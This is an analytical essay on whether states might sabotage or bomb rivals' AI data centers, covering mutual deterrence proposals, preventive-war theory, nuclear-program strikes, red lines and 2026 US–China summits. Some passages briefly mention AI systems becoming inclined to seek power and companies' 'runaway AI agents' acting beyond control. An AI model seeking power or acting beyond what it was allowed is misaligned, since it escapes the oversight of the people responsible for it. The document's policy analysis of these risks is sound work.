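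The last years of such an arrangement could be the most dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that as projects became harder to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. A state might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training an advanced model inside. The two philosophers do not reject deterrence, because a race without it could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect AI safety. A delay would give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, but governments might use that time to train AI systems to overpower their rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power.

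### Who would be the aggressor?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance. They argue that a bid for superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that a state threatening to disrupt it is defending itself. They accept that few people see AI development this way now, but expect norms to change as officials understand the danger. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

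This may prove right as a prediction, since governments that believed a rival was about to gain permanent control over them would probably care little about what was normal in 2025. But it is wrong about current law, because building a powerful weapon is not an armed attack and doesn't permit force in self-defense. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point about politics, arguing that most governments regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous, and that MAIM would need them to reverse that judgment.

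The claim also needs a clearer test of what counts as a bid for dominance. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. These companies are mainly private and American, and they describe their aims as scientific or commercial. If planning were enough, Beijing could already accuse the United States of an act of war. Otherwise, the two governments would have to agree on a later stage, which raises the earlier problem of finding a visible threshold.

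Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Those efforts were preventive and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would bomb a data center in the other country.

### Does MAIM already describe the world?

The original paper said that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the leading AI powers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, was more cautious, saying that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic and predicting that it would become the default.

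The weaker version fits 2026 better. If fear of sabotage were restraining the leading developers, they should have slowed down or at least avoided the most provocative research. Instead, Anthropic's best unreleased model gained 10.5 points on its capability index between August and November, as much as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later. Chip restrictions have probably slowed Chinese developers, but refusing to sell chips is different from threatening to attack the project that uses them.

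Neither the United States nor China has publicly told the other to stop a particular training run or face sabotage. Their disputes in 2026 concerned distillation, trade secrets and chips. Iran threatened American-owned AI data centers in the Gulf if the United States attacked it again, but it did not demand that anyone stop developing AI. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think as MAIM assumes. American officials believe they can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

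Secret sabotage could be under way, but it would not support the claim, because sabotage that a victim blames on faulty chips can slow a project but can't persuade anyone to abandon it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM can work only if the main governments believe in it.

That belief could spread quickly if AI gave one country a sudden military advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, suggests that a government-run American project to build superintelligence might lead China to threaten sabotage. Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM dynamics will delay AI development by at least six months. To get this figure, he multiplied his own guesses at the probabilities that China will fear being disempowered, that it will act on the fear, and that the United States will back down.

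Several critics would rather reduce a rival's motive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient. Another proposal is to reassure the rival that the leader will not use AI to subjugate it. The first policy conflicts directly with MAIM, because the owner of a data center that can survive sabotage has less to fear from a nervous rival, and the rival has less hope of stopping the owner without a larger attack.

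## When might a state attack a rival's AI project first?

A state is most likely to attack first if its leaders expect a rival to gain a large and lasting advantage from AI, believe a strike would prevent that, and think they could survive the response. Leaders in Washington or Beijing could come to fear such an advantage, but they would doubt they could bomb a nuclear-armed rival without serious retaliation. Covert sabotage is less risky, so it is the more likely form of attack.

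### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail is that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise how it will behave once it is strong. Its rival may then prefer a war now to a much worse position later, even if neither side wants to fight.

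Suppose Country A expects Country B to finish an AI system next year that would let B win any war between them. B promises to respect A's borders and to keep trading with A forever. B's leaders may mean it, but next year nothing would stop them, or their successors, from breaking the promise. A could ask for a safeguard that takes effect immediately, such as inspectors in B's data centers. If B refuses, A has to choose between accepting the danger and attacking before B finishes the system.

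This reasoning can lead to war only if the shift in power is large and fast. If B gained strength over 20 years, A could catch up, find allies, or renegotiate along the way.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state chooses whether to build up its power. If rivals can see a weapons program and would attack it, a government has good reason not to start it. In their model, preventive wars come from doubt about what the other side is building. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programs that no longer existed. By this logic, a secret AI project is more likely to lead to war than a visible one, and a state could be attacked over a project it doesn't have.

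### A rough condition for attacking

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. Attacking pays if

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if left alone, s is the chance that a strike prevents this, L is the loss the attacker would otherwise suffer, and C is the cost of the war that follows. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

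| Situation | q | s | L | C | q × s × L | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing, little fear of the rival | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Bombing, more fear of the rival | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| More fear, but a 10% risk of nuclear war | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | 9 | No |
| More fear, but the rival has dispersed its chips | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Covert sabotage, little fear of the rival | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

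With s, L and C as in the top row, the attacker breaks even when q is about 0.17. A shift from "probably harmless" to "somewhat worrying" is therefore enough to change whether attacking is worthwhile. Intelligence agencies can't measure q nearly that precisely.

The nuclear row adds 10 to C for a 10% risk of nuclear war, on the assumption that such a war would be as bad for the attacker as the defeat it fears. Bombing would then be worthwhile only if q were above 0.5. Sabotage can be worthwhile at a low q even though it usually fails, because a state that expects to avoid blame risks little.

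The formula has serious gaps. It compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a government could also restrict chip sales, negotiate, or steal the rival's model. A strike that merely delays the rival counts toward s only if the delay is long enough to matter. The result also depends on L, which nobody can measure. A leader who thought losing the race would mean national extinction might put L at 1,000, and would then attack at any q above about 2%.

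### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies preventive-war theory to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Its framework has four variables, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

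The formula above covers all of these except inevitability, which can matter a great deal. Suppose a government already sees a 60% chance of a war with a loss of 5, whatever it does. Attacking now would add only 2 to its expected loss. At q = 0.1, where bombing was not worthwhile before, the benefit of 3 would exceed that added loss. Two governments that have convinced themselves that war is coming, over Taiwan for example, would therefore need much less evidence about AI to attack.

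Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which this kind of pressure might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version published by RAND, reaches the same conclusion. Because no such situation has ever occurred, these judgments are better treated as careful reasoning than as measured risks.

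The ranking makes sense because a state that already has AGI would be better placed to attack. It would know what AGI can do instead of guessing from spies' reports. It might also use AGI to break into the rival's data centers or weaken its retaliation, which would raise s and lower C. A state that had fallen behind would have to attack a stronger rival with worse information.

The state that is behind has more to lose, however. If a second country builds AGI, the leader loses its dominance but keeps its independence, while a country without AGI might fear losing both. MAIM's advocates therefore concentrate on states that are afraid because they are behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, MAIM's advocates should worry at least as much about what the leader would do to keep its dominance.

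### What a theft would change

Theft is the fastest way to end a monopoly on AGI, because a rival that copies the weights could have the same model the next day, while training its own would take months and the leader may notice. The period just after a theft could be especially dangerous, because the leader would have a new reason to attack and would still hold most of its advantage until the thief had the model running at scale.

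If q now means the chance that the monopoly ends, a theft would push it close to 1. But L would be smaller, because the victim would lose its lead rather than face domination. If L were 20 and s stayed at 0.3, the benefit of an attack would be 6, barely above the cost of 5 in the top row and far below the 15 for a nuclear-armed rival. The real value of s would probably be lower, since the thief could hide copies of the file anywhere.

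A leading state whose model was stolen could still use force to limit what the thief gained. Using the model to speed up AI research, unlike running it for a few hackers, would take thousands of chips, most likely in large buildings. If the leading state attacked, it would probably target the thief's biggest data centers and accept that it could not destroy the copy.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese spies use an employee's access to steal the leading American company's best model, copying it in pieces from many servers in under two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the theft, and the company tells the White House. The president then orders cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its compute to a well-protected site cut off from outside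 networks. Both countries then reposition forces around Taiwan.

These steps are invented, so they aren't evidence of what a real president would do, but they show how retaliation can spread. The president can't recover the file and so attacks the project that will use it, and when that fails, the confrontation moves to a place where both sides have warships. The victim in the story also learns of the theft unusually early. In most known cases of technology theft, the victim took months or years to find out, and by then an attack would have achieved much less.

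Good security would reduce the danger by protecting the leader from this shock, and it would cost a tiny fraction of what a war would. But it would also make sabotage relatively more attractive to a laggard, as harsh penalties for theft would.

### How much would leaders fear losing?

In practice, q is whatever a few leaders believe it is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a big advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. People in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, so real officials might be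 more cautious. Still, it is worrying that a disagreement over how to define AGI could affect a decision about war.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Keeping leaders ignorant of what advanced AI might do seems reckless, but leaders who take the most dramatic forecasts seriously are also the most likely to attack. AI companies add to this problem when they tell investors and officials that superintelligence is imminent, whether or not they are right.

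There are good reasons to doubt that AGI would leave a rival defenseless. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on military power, notes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try. It adds that AGI would have no reliable way into systems kept off outside networks. Those systems are less secure than this suggests, since Stuxnet is thought to have reached Natanz on removable drives, and AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. But to gain a decisive advantage over China or the United States, an attacker would have to disable that country's nuclear forces almost completely, including submarines at sea, which would take far more than breaking into many computers.

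*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities available to more people. The answer affects whether a strike makes sense, because bombing one rival's data centers would do very little to reduce a danger that comes from many small groups.

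### An American call to plan for strikes

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, brought strikes on Chinese data centers into the public debate with CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The report assumes, without predicting, that AGI exists or is imminent, and examines what the United States and China would do in four phases: while both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do. It also recommends that officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project, though the summary of recommendations does not mention bombing.

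*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a state that has fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, and that this might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He wants the government to consider such strikes, including before China has AGI, and to work out which sites it would hit, with what weapons, and at what risk of a general war.

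He does not recommend carrying them out. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after the report came out, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

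Much of the coverage lost this distinction. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, said the report suggested strikes. A headline on the Chinese news site Guancha called the idea extremely reckless, and a Shanghai researcher, Peng Jiahao, told Kankan News that Americans were talking this way because they were getting anxious. 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, acknowledged that a think tank does not make American policy but said that airing the idea poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers over what China might or might not do with its data centers.

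Stokes has a reasonable case for studying the question. Officials who had never examined it would be more likely to make a bad decision in a crisis, and a study might well conclude that strikes would fail. But a public call for planning gives China a reason to disperse and protect its data centers and to prepare a response. American models were also months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026, so a Chinese official could use the same reasoning to plan attacks on data centers in Texas.

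The report also recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Stokes thinks that China's alleged record of taking American technology would justify this, though he concedes that American intelligence agencies have not been organized for such work in decades. Stealing a model would be far less dangerous than bombing the building that runs it. But if Washington kept this option, it would struggle to persuade other governments that stealing weights deserves the most severe penalties.

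### What the nuclear record suggests

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear programs. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or considered doing so. It found that states mostly attacked or considered attacking when they felt highly threatened by the other country, for example because the two had fought before.

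China's nuclear program in the early 1960s is the closest parallel to an AI race between great powers. In July 1963, President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that even a successful strike might delay the program by only four or five years. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

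China tested its first bomb a month later. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), show how incomplete American intelligence was. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used enriched uranium, so American bombers might have spared the most important plant. The planners had satellite photographs of large factories, but anyone judging a rival's progress toward AGI would have to learn about algorithms, which satellites can't photograph.

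Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981, appears to have made Iraq try harder to build a nuclear weapon. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret weapons program, when Iraq had previously only been drifting toward one. The political scientist Dan Reiter reported that the program's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. The raid is often cited as a success because it destroyed the reactor before it started operating and Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. Iraq also had no nuclear weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The raid's critics have the better case, because the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and was under international inspection. A government whose AI data center was bombed could likewise respond with a larger project in places that are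 harder to find.

Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria worked better. Syria denied that it had been building one, did not retaliate, and is not known to have tried again. North Korea had apparently helped build the reactor, and Syria could not easily replace that help. An AI project that depended on smuggled chips might be similarly hard to rebuild, but China depends on them less every year as it makes more of its own.

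In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and nine days later American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on two enrichment plants. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran retaliated directly against the United States with a missile attack on an American base in Qatar, which it announced beforehand and which killed nobody. Less than nine months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. The 2025 strikes had gained them only a pause, even though they had control of the air and good intelligence.

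None of the countries attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons. In 1969, after fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had a small arsenal by then, and Moscow did not attack. There are too few cases to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that the likely damage from retaliation deters states more than uncertainty about success does. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the record suggests that neither would bomb the other's data centers except in desperation. It gives much less reason to expect states to refrain from hacking, or from attacking a country with a promising AI project and no nuclear weapons.

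### Making an attack less tempting

Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development across many well-protected data centers, with spare capacity, so that losing a few would not stop it. This lowers s, as in the fourth row of the table. But a rival that sees its target becoming harder to hit each month has a reason to attack before the dispersal is finished. It would therefore be safer to disperse data centers now, while few leaders think AGI is imminent, than during a crisis.

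A leader could also reduce the fear behind q. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. But as Fearon pointed out, a rival has little reason to trust a promise of restraint that the stronger side can abandon later. The promise would be more believable if the rival could check it, as with a limit on the size of training clusters, though such a limit would constrain AI development less as algorithms improved.

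Shared dangers may encourage cooperation more than promises do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modeled the race as a series of games and found that adding the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a selfish reason to go slowly, so its rival doesn't have to rely on its goodwill.

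## Have governments declared such red lines, and would declaring them help?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly promised a specific penalty for stealing a frontier model or sabotaging a training run. American threats about cyberattacks are broad, and Chinese officials have said almost nothing about how they would respond to an attack on China's AI developers. Declaring a red line against theft, backed by sanctions, would probably help a little. Publicly promising military force probably wouldn't help, because few people would believe that a government would use it over a copied file.

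### American statements

The closest thing to an American declaration is the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released in March. The administration promises to "secure the data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI". It also warns that it will not confine its responses to cyberspace, and cites American operations against Iran's nuclear sites and Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But the promise about AI concerns protection, and the warning covers all cyber threats, so a foreign government could not tell whether stealing model weights would bring an indictment or an air strike. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier policy.

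Other documents from 2026 leave the same gap. The June executive order's pledge to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (quoted in Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*, 2026) is just as general. The April memorandum on distillation named no penalty either, and writers at Lawfare said they were "sadly, underwhelmed". In June, Remler complained in the CNAS report *Red Lines* (2026) that no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions of any kind since 2024. That is true only if trade blacklisting doesn't count as a sanction, since the Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025.

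Some existing commitments would cover AI without mentioning it. Congress requires sanctions for significant thefts of trade secrets, and the theft of a frontier model would very likely qualify, though no official seems to have said so. President Trump's order on Qatar would apply to a missile strike on a data center in Doha.

The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and finance, and AI isn't one of them. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centers the 17th. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a broader sector that includes model weights. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, designation brings companies threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free.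 Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead the new sector.

Designating AI infrastructure as critical could matter abroad, even though it isn't a threat. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States and China agreed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that breach international law. Each government decides which of its systems are critical, and Britain added data centers to its list in 2024. If the United States added AI infrastructure to its list, it would have a stronger basis for saying that sabotage of a training cluster broke a rule China had accepted. The rule covers only damage, so it wouldn't help against the theft of model weights.

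### Chinese statements

Chinese officials have mostly responded to accusations. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in April an embassy spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported that Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had not read the reports and urged the US to stop making unfounded accusations. Neither official said what China would do if another state stole or sabotaged a Chinese model.

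China has formal red lines. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping told President Biden that there were four, including China's "development right". An attack on a leading Chinese AI developer might cross that line. But American chip controls might cross it too, and China has answered those with trade measures, so the phrase is little help in predicting how Beijing would respond to sabotage.

In January 2025, DeepSeek restricted new registrations after what it called large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media traced the attacks to American internet addresses, but that doesn't show that the US government was involved. Beijing announced no penalty. A few days of disrupted chatbot service is much less serious than a ruined training run, so the lack of a penalty is weak evidence of Chinese restraint.

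The most explicit Chinese threat came from Hu Xijin, a private citizen and retired editor of the state-run Global Times. After Jacob Stokes called for planning strikes on Chinese data centers, Hu wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. He wanted China to respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and targets in the United States with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. He said his aim was to deter war, and noted that officials on both sides avoid discussing such scenarios in public. American commanders could easily mistake a conventionally armed intercontinental missile for a nuclear one.

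Chinese scholars and commentators tend to see American warnings about AI as attempts to hold China back. An essay from Fudan University described the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls that reveals American unease. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said Washington had sought AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. Beijing might see an American red line the same way. The line could still deter Beijing if it believed the penalty would be imposed, even if it thought the penalty unfair.

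### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. An article from Fudan University (2026) credited the first meeting, in Beijing in May, with making the framework for AI talks more pragmatic. The second, in Washington in September, ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). It produced two written commitments, which both governments published in nearly identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

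The White House said Trump and Xi had settled on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text refers to AI. More importantly, neither quoted passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or prohibits any action.

A channel could still keep Beijing from mistaking a company's runaway agents for an American attack, but only if Chinese officials answered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Both governments seem aware of the problem, since they also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

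The results of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, are less certain. Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported this agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement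 would work.

Even a written version would leave data centers exposed, because a general who personally ordered a missile strike on one would be keeping humans involved. The United States also kept up trade pressure alongside the talks, tightening its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the leaders met, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

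### Clear threats and vague ones

A rival that knows exactly where a red line is will be less likely to cross it by accident. But it will also know how much it can do without being punished, and the government that drew the line will be committed to responding even when a response would be unwise. A vague threat leaves the government free to choose its response and may make the rival cautious about a wider range of acts. But the rival may misjudge which acts would bring a response, or conclude that the threat is not real.

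In June 2021, after criminals shut down a major American fuel pipeline, President Joe Biden gave Russian President Vladimir Putin a list of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and said they should be off limits. That September, a ransomware gang attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. The cooperative protested that it belonged to a protected sector, and the gang replied that it didn't qualify. Although the gang was not a government, a foreign intelligence service could similarly argue that a red line protecting frontier models didn't cover a model just short of the frontier.

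An invented example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a rival can steal any share of a developer's secrets, and each 1% is worth 1 point to it. The victim draws a clear line at 30% and will impose a penalty costing 80 points on anyone who crosses it. The rival can take just under 30% and keep about 30 points, or take everything and keep 20 after the penalty, so it stops at the line. Now suppose the victim keeps the line secret, and the rival thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Taking x% then brings an expected gain of

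x − 80 × (x/100) = 0.2x

which keeps rising with x, so the rival takes everything. If the penalty costs 120 points, the expected gain from the secret line becomes −0.2x, and the rival takes nothing. The clear line would still let it take nearly 30%.

In this example, a vague threat works better than a clear one only if the penalty outweighs the whole prize. Sanctions are rarely that severe, so a government relying on them should say clearly what will trigger them. Vagueness makes more sense for threats of force. The calculation assumes that the rival is sure the penalty will follow and cares only about its average gain. A smaller penalty might deter a more cautious rival.

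### Obama's red line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, President Obama told reporters that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria would change his "calculus." He didn't say how many weapons he meant or what he would do, but many people took the remark as a promise to use force.

Syrian forces first used chemical weapons on a smaller scale than Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" suggested. In June 2013 the White House concluded that they had carried out several small attacks with the nerve agent sarin, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and it promised the rebels more military support. On August 21, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Obama prepared to strike Syria. After Britain's parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed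 unlikely to give.

Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty banning them and handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals, and Obama called off the strike. But in 2014 Syrian forces began dropping chlorine, which has many civilian uses and was easier to deny. They used sarin again in April 2017, and President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase involved. Another deadly chemical attack followed a year later.

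Critics say that Obama damaged American credibility by not striking Syria. His defenders answer that bombing could never have destroyed as many weapons as inspectors removed. The defenders are right about the weapons, and the deal to remove them probably depended on the Syrian government's fear of an attack. But Obama made his threat to prevent the use of chemical weapons, and it failed. His wording was vague enough to invite testing, and because he made the threat publicly, he came under heavy pressure to act on it.

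A president who warned of "serious consequences" for "major" AI theft would face the same problem. A thief could start with a few credentials or part of a weights file, and officials would argue over whether that was major. A settlement like Syria's would also be harder to reach, because inspectors can't collect every copy of a model as they did the chemicals.

### A public line backed by sanctions

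Sanctions suit a declared red line because a government can repeat them and adjust them to the harm. Announcing them beforehand would also make them harder to bargain away. In 2025, Washington reportedly dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security for the sake of a trade truce, which would have been politically harder if a president had publicly promised the sanctions. The line need only cover successful thefts by foreign intelligence services.

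The main difficulty is that a trade blacklist barely hurts an intelligence agency, while a penalty on the ministry that oversees it or on a large bank would invite retaliation. The US government would have to decide whether it was willing to accept that retaliation before announcing the red line, and if it wasn't, it would be better not to announce one.

Defenders of ambiguity can point out that officials don't yet know which thefts will matter most. A line around "frontier weights" might cover both the theft of an aging chatbot and the theft of a model that can automate AI research, which are very different acts. A vague policy also leaves room for mistakes, since an apparent attack may turn out to be the work of a company's runaway AI agents, and it avoids promising force that international law would not allow. The United States has long declined to say whether it would defend Taiwan, and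 China has not invaded, though it has other reasons to hesitate.

An ambiguous threat over AI is much less believable because the United States has no comparable history of military planning and arms sales to support it. Washington could state publicly which thefts will bring sanctions but leave open how it would respond to physical or highly destructive attacks. It could give Beijing more detail in private, where both governments could back down with less embarrassment.

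### Preparing to survive an attack

Frelinger and Mueller propose relying less on threats. In their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. The name recalls nuclear forces that could "ride out" a first strike, so the countries that had them did not need to launch at the first warning.

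A resilient country doesn't have to know how close its rival is to AGI. If engineers can restart a training run at another site, the president has days or weeks to investigate instead of hours. The same preparations also help against accidents and power failures.

Resilience is also expensive. The American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, so keeping spare chips ready would mean turning away customers or delaying research. Resilience also does little about theft. And if a rival's AI could overwhelm American defenses within weeks, intact data centers might not be enough. Frelinger and Mueller want to prepare defenses for that danger too, but nobody knows whether those defenses would work.

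### Promising not to attack

Mazarr also emphasizes resilience, but he proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to preempt the other's AI progress, and that Washington write the commitment into its doctrine. He would support it with better intelligence on China's AI programs, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and the ability to retaliate if attacked. He calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

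He bases his case on a prediction that superintelligence will take "a thousand incremental steps", with progress much faster in some fields than others, and that discoveries will need years of testing and manufacturing before they change the balance of power. If he is right, there may never be a moment when a state must strike or accept permanent defeat, so each government would give up little by promising not to strike. The promise could also make it easier to cooperate on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

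Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't overcome the distrust between the two countries, and that a sudden leap in AI could change their thinking, an important caveat given the pace of AI progress in 2026. His proposals also conflict, because he wants Washington to be more open about its intentions but also to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. Hidden data centers and more American spying on Chinese laboratories would probably both alarm Beijing.

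A limited pledge might be easier to keep. The two governments could promise not to damage each other's civilian data centers in peacetime while continuing to spy. That would give officials a clear reason to reject sabotage as a routine tool of competition, though it wouldn't stop a desperate government.

### A treaty enforced by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, believes that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's 2025 draft treaty turns this proposal into legal rules, with the United States and China leading. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, require inspectors to monitor large groups of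 AI chips, and allow members to act against a violator, by force if other measures failed.

If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the case for such a treaty is very strong. A data center that could cause human extinction would threaten every country, whoever owns it, and bombing it would be the lesser harm. The ban would also bind the countries enforcing it, unlike a threat to sabotage only rivals. Governments would know the limit in advance and could check it by counting chips, which is much easier than guessing whether a rival is seeking dominance. If states believed the threat, the countries enforcing the ban might never have to carry it out.

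But most governments don't accept the premise, and AI researchers disagree widely about it. The cap would also be hard to maintain. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than chips.

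Enforcement would be most believable against a small country with one large data center. Between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, the treaty would last only as long as both wanted to keep it. Inspections could give each government evidence that the other was complying, and that reassurance might matter more than the threat of force.
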